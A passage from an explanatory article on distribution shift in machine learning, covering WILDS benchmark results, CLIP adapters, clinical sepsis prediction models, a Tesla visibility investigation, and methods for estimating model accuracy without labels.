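| Land use, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO did not consistently beat standard training. CORAL did slightly better on animal photos, and all three did better on comments, the only task in which every test domain also appeared in training. Even on comments, Group DRO scored 70.0%, barely above the 69.2% from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments. The versions of CORAL and IRM used on this task also balanced the groups, and Koh and colleagues attribute their gains to that balancing.

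On some tasks the penalties kept the network from fitting even its training data well. On the molecule data, standard training scored 36.1 on its own training examples, while CORAL scored 20.0 and IRM 15.9. A method aimed at a known cause of the shift can do better. Earlier researchers closed the gap on a variant of the tumour data by varying the stain colours in the training images.

### Shifts that did no harm

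Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell, so the drops on all ten WILDS datasets do not show how common such failures are. They also describe real shifts that they left out, several of which caused little or no drop in performance.

One dataset consisted of images from car cameras, and the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or pedestrians, appeared in each image. A model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on both day and night images, scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images that excluded daytime. The effect of a shift can depend on the task, however. Other researchers had found losses at night when models had to outline objects or draw boxes around them. Koh and colleagues suspect that tail lights are enough to detect a car but not to draw an accurate box around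 it.

Distribution shift over time had little effect on how accurately models predicted Amazon review ratings. A model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate on any later year than a model trained on reviews from 2014 to 2018.

### Large pretrained models

The WILDS models of 2021 were trained from scratch or from fairly small pretrained networks. Many developers now start from a model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions on a very large collection of captioned images. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. Developers can also fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples.

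In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) added an adapter, a small set of extra trainable layers, to CLIP and two related models. They trained the adapters on wildlife-camera photographs from either the African savanna or the south-western United States. The table gives accuracy on American photographs from camera locations not in the training set.

| Model | No further training | Adapter trained on African photos | Adapter trained on American photos |
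|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.7% | 16.2% | 69.1% |
| Long-CLIP | 37.6% | 18.7% | 69.2% |
| BioCLIP | 14.5% | 8.6% | 63.5% |

With the adapter trained on African photographs, CLIP scored 84.8% on new African photographs but only about 16% on American ones, a drop of almost 69 points. The American photographs were somewhat harder, but an adapter trained on other American photographs scored 69.1% on them, which leaves 53 points of the drop attributable to unfamiliarity. Not all of this is due to place, since the two collections contain different species. Still, the African training cut CLIP's accuracy on the American photographs to less than half of what it was without any wildlife training.

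Other methods avoided that loss but gained little. The best two models trained on African photographs scored about 40% on American ones, two or three points above Long-CLIP without that training. One of the two was the researchers' own model, WildIng, which adds a written description of each animal to the image features. The researchers reasoned that a description of a coyote changes less between places than the background does.

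Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, also report that fine-tuning raises CLIP's in-distribution accuracy but often lowers its accuracy under shift. They examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks its internal activity into recognizable features such as "ladder" or "red paint". After ordinary fine-tuning, the network used only 19% of the features it had used before. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks raised this to 43%. Their method penalizes the network for activating features that were inactive before fine-tuning, and it matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. The change in CLIP's features cannot fully explain the wildlife result, because an adapter leaves CLIP's own layers unchanged, so the damage there must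 have come from the layers it adds.

It is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for models trained on much of the web. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for objects in ordinary photographs and street scenes that a model would probably not associate with the picture, because they are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fitted its image. An object counted as hard if both models gave its name a low score or ranked a wrong name above it. The researchers then asked ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether each object was present.

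Most of the ten models were 20 to 30 points less accurate on the hard objects than on ordinary ones, and the gap for GPT-4o was 26 points. The errors were mainly omissions, which matter most in uses such as driving. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the hard objects by about 10 points for three models, including Google's Gemini.

These figures probably overstate the effect of distribution shift. The objects were selected because two models failed on them, so similar models will tend to fail on them too. WILDS likewise selected for performance losses. A small object at the edge of a street scene may also be hard for any model, whatever its training data. GPT-4o and the other models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the drop may be a different size for current models.

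A good result on one such test is also weak evidence of a good result on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for that task. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1% on new examples from its training source and 86.0% on one of the other datasets, but 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also removed the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicted, much as effective robustness does, and checked whether the remainders for different datasets rose and fell together during training. For a given pair of datasets, the remainders moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. The experiment covered only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and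 larger models may be more consistent.

### When the right answer changes

In most of these examples the correct label stays the same, so a coyote should be labeled a coyote whatever the background. Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The WILDS researchers found this in data they left out of the benchmark, where the task was to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. A protein can bind a DNA sequence in one type of cell and not in another, because it works with different partners there. For one protein, models trained and tested on a single cell type scored 62.4 on average, while models that had to fit several types at once scored 54.1. Koh and colleagues suspect that the model was too simple or that its inputs lacked the information needed to tell the cases apart.

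They also describe concept shift as common in medicine, where clinical procedures and label definitions change. The X-ray study probably contains an example. At Mount Sinai, a report was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The criteria at the other two sites were stricter, so the same X-ray could have been positive at one hospital and negative at another.

Tabular data, such as census or insurance records, seem especially prone to concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that it was the most common kind. A likely reason is that a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, whereas a row in a table leaves out much of what determines the outcome. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may have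 different chances of having a job because only one lives near a factory, which no column records.

Reweighting the training examples by P_new(x) / P_old(x), the remedy for covariate shift, cannot repair this. The reweighted data follow

P_old(x) P_old(y|x) × P_new(x) / P_old(x) = P_new(x) P_old(y|x)

Reweighting the old data gives the inputs their new frequencies, but the labels still follow the old relation. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain profile have jobs in the old state and 40% in the new one (invented figures). A model trained on the old data predicts "employed" for all of them and is right 40% of the time in the new state. Giving those records ten times the weight doesn't change the prediction, because 80% of them are still labeled "employed".

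## Measurements of systems in use

Many American hospitals continuously run prediction models on patient records, which are also tabular data. A large share of these models come from Epic Systems, whose software stores more than 325 million patient records. Epic trains each model on data from a small number of hospitals and offers it to its other customers, so outside researchers can test the same finished model at many sites not involved in its development. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 of these external validations, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared their results with the AUROC that Epic reports for each model.

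| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58, 0.65 |

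The largest shortfalls were in the models for sepsis, end-of-life care and missed appointments. The most closely studied of these is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. None of the eleven external results for the first sepsis model reached the bottom of Epic's range, and at the hospital where it performed worst, the model was barely better than guessing. The deterioration index performed about as well as reported on average, but its results also varied a good deal between sites. Its lowest score came from a group of 500 COVID patients.

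Some of the variation reflects who was in each study. The end-of-life model had an AUROC of 0.82 among people aged 65 or older, but 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among cancer patients in hospital. Ranking a frail patient above a healthy one is easier than ranking two seriously ill patients, so AUROC tends to fall when the patients resemble each other. Conversely, mixing data from two very different hospitals raised the score in the pneumonia X-ray study.

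Patel and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap between Epic's figures and theirs: overfitting to the development data, different patients, change over time and different alert thresholds. Different thresholds can't directly explain the gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Patel and colleagues also warn that hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them, in which case the true gap is larger.

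### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organizations still used the first one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

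| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarms among encounters without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

One hospital can't safely copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss every patient whose score peaked between 14 and 36 and catch fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Epic's recommended starting point for evaluating the model is 25, which is too high for Michigan to catch 60% of its cases and lower than the other three sites need.

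Part of the spread may come from the tuning, since each site in effect ran its own version of the model. But the end-of-life model also gave very different results in different patient groups at the same threshold. At a threshold of 45, it flagged 63% of the metastatic cancer patients who died and 30% of those who survived. Among people aged 65 or older, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who survived.

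Even a well-chosen threshold does not fix how many alerts are right. If a share p of patients have sepsis, an alert catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alerts that are right = s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

Of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 would involve sepsis, and the alert would catch 25 of them. It would also flag 163 (17%) of the other 959, so only 25 of 188 alerts would be correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

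Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognizing sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, while at Michigan and Oregon most began later, among patients with longer and more complicated stays. The AUROC figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The AUROC therefore overstates how much protection the model gives at a hospital that is slow to run blood tests.

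### How much of the drop comes from distribution shift

Part of the first model's fall from at least 0.76 to 0.65 may come from which predictions were counted, rather than from the move to new hospitals. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. A model can score well by relying on these orders, but it then gives the doctor no new information, and its score will fall when researchers count only the predictions made early enough to help.

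The timing of the alerts in Houston fits this explanation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits. Among the visits with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The model gave an alert within the six hours before sepsis began in 14.7% of cases. The researchers suspect that it did badly partly because Houston's patients, most of them Hispanic or Black, differed from those in Epic's development data. But they note that Epic had developed the model with a different definition of sepsis, and their study could not separate the two causes.

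The choice of sepsis definition alone can greatly change a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the second model's scores for the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition on which the hospitals had trained the model, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. That is a difference of 0.09 with the same patients and model, compared with the first model's gap of 0.11 to 0.18. A change of definition is formally a concept shift, but it comes from the evaluators rather than the patients.

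The scoring method can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second model, without local tuning, at three other Boston-area hospitals. They first gave each patient one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This method, which is close to common practice, gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then checked, hour by hour, whether a high recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and it was 0.53 when they also simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do.

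The single-score method makes the model look better because it excludes false alarms that come well before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The two methods measure different things, so a reader who compares a per-patient figure from one hospital with a per-prediction figure from another could mistake the difference for a failure to generalize.

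The best evidence that the first sepsis model's performance depends on the hospital comes from one of the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled. One team tested the model at nine hospitals using the same method, and the AUROC still ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs also had by far the highest rates of sepsis, about 12% of patients. Their patients may have been unlike those in Epic's training data, or they may have been so ill that any model would have ranked them poorly. The wheat researchers separated these two explanations by training a second model on local images, but no comparable experiment exists for the first sepsis model.

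The second model beat the first at all four of Wong's sites, where the first had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, but this does not show that local tuning caused the improvement. In the same release, Epic added tuning, replaced a regression with an ensemble of decision trees and revised the method in response to earlier criticism. All four sites tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not measure what tuning contributed. The untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 in Tuttle's study is within the range of the tuned sites, which suggests that tuning may not be essential everywhere, but the patients and the scoring method were different. Measuring the effect of tuning would require running a tuned and an untuned copy on the same patients.

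### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Buyers of language models face a similar problem when they use published scores to predict performance on their own work. For example, two models could have the same average score on a set of public benchmarks, while one completes 80% of a company's own tasks and the other 60% (invented figures). The benchmarks would then be a poor guide to choosing between them for that work.

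Such a gap could have causes other than distribution shift. The company's tasks may require skills that none of the benchmarks test. An average over many benchmarks can also hide differences in the models' strengths, and leaked questions could have raised one model's average more than the other's. To attribute the gap to shift, researchers would need to know what each model was trained on and compare each model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task.

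### Driving in poor visibility

Accident investigators have even less control over the comparison, because they start from failures. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver assistance system, after four reported crashes in fog, glare or dust. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it from a preliminary stage to an engineering analysis, which could lead the agency to seek a recall, as Transport Topics reported. The new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The case was still open on August 6, when the agency gave Tesla more time to answer some of its questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

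NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and FSD now relies only on cameras. Its software is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

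Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency did not know which vehicles had the update.

These findings concern particular crashes. On whether the system has a defect, the agency wrote only that the data "raise concerns". Its closing document does not describe Tesla's training data, so it doesn't show whether fog and glare were rare in training, which would make this a case of distribution shift. The cameras may instead have recorded too little information for any model to find the car ahead, as with the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. There is no crash rate, because calculating one would require the distance driven in poor visibility with the system on. The count of nine may also be too low, since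 gaps in Tesla's data and labels made it impossible to identify crashes consistently.

### Detecting failure without the right answers

The Tesla investigation is mainly about whether a system can detect that it has stopped working well. Most operators have to judge this from outside the model, and the direct way is to compare recent predictions with outcomes. Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, where they ran the sepsis model for over five months with its scores hidden from doctors. They calculated its AUROC every week and found no drift.

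This check becomes less reliable once alerts go live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders are part of the usual definition of sepsis, so the alert can make it more likely that the patient is recorded as having sepsis and that the prediction is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues, who studied live systems, acknowledge this risk. They found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

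In many other uses, the correct answers come late or never. A lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains, so operators watch the inputs instead. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that changes in the inputs are only weakly related to lost accuracy. A short delay in updating one important column may do much more harm than a fault that empties a whole group of columns the model barely uses.

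Researchers have also developed ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. One method uses the model's confidence. On old, labelled data, the operator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new predictions above that threshold is the estimate. Another method uses how often different models agree. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across models, and counted a method as effective if this correlation exceeded 0.7.

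| Dataset | What changed | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Newly collected photos | 0.72 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Animals in photos (WILDS) | Camera | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
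| Tumour tissue (WILDS) | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst group only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. Even so, fewer than half were effective on ImageNet-C. On most datasets with shifts from data collection, fewer than half worked, and the results were worst on subpopulation shifts. On the tumour data, the agreement method ranked the models in nearly reverse order, so an operator who relied on it would have tended to choose a worse model.

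Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains the failures on subpopulation shifts. In a set of celebrity portraits, for instance, models learn to associate blond hair with women and then classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so their confidence doesn't reveal the error. Models that share a shortcut may also agree on the same wrong answer.

A high rank correlation helps someone choose among dozens of models, but most operators need more than a ranking. A hospital with one sepsis model, for example, needs to know whether that model is still accurate enough to use.

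Other methods estimate a single model's score, but they depend on assumptions about what has changed. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a software fault has replaced real activity counts with zeros, which leaves their loyalty unchanged. The researchers simulated both cases and tried two estimators. Reweighting, the remedy for covariate shift, assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old labelled ones and assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct.

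| What happened | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well when its assumption held. When the assumption failed, or when both changes happened together, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed. Reweighting fails after the software fault because the meaning of a zero changes: old customers with no activity were often about to leave, but many of the new zeros belong to active listeners. Leest and colleagues propose using data pipeline records to identify what broke, then reproducing both the fault and the change in customers on old labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in their tests with simulated faults, but it can account only for faults that the operator's instruments record.

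The remaining option is to pay people to label a sample of recent cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases this takes for a system that acts only when it is confident and otherwise defers to a person. Suppose the operator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the system's actions are wrong. In 179 labelled cases, a system with a 10% error rate would make about 18 errors on average, and would make 11 or fewer just under 5% of the time. The operator can therefore certify the system if it makes no more than 11 errors. A system with a true error rate of 5% has about an 80% chance of passing.

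To get a separate guarantee for each of fifty patient groups or product lines, the operator needs 450 labelled cases per group, or 22,500 altogether. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, this rises to 13,407 cases per group, or about 670,000 altogether. The guarantee covers only the distribution the labelled cases came from, so the operator has to collect new ones after another shift.
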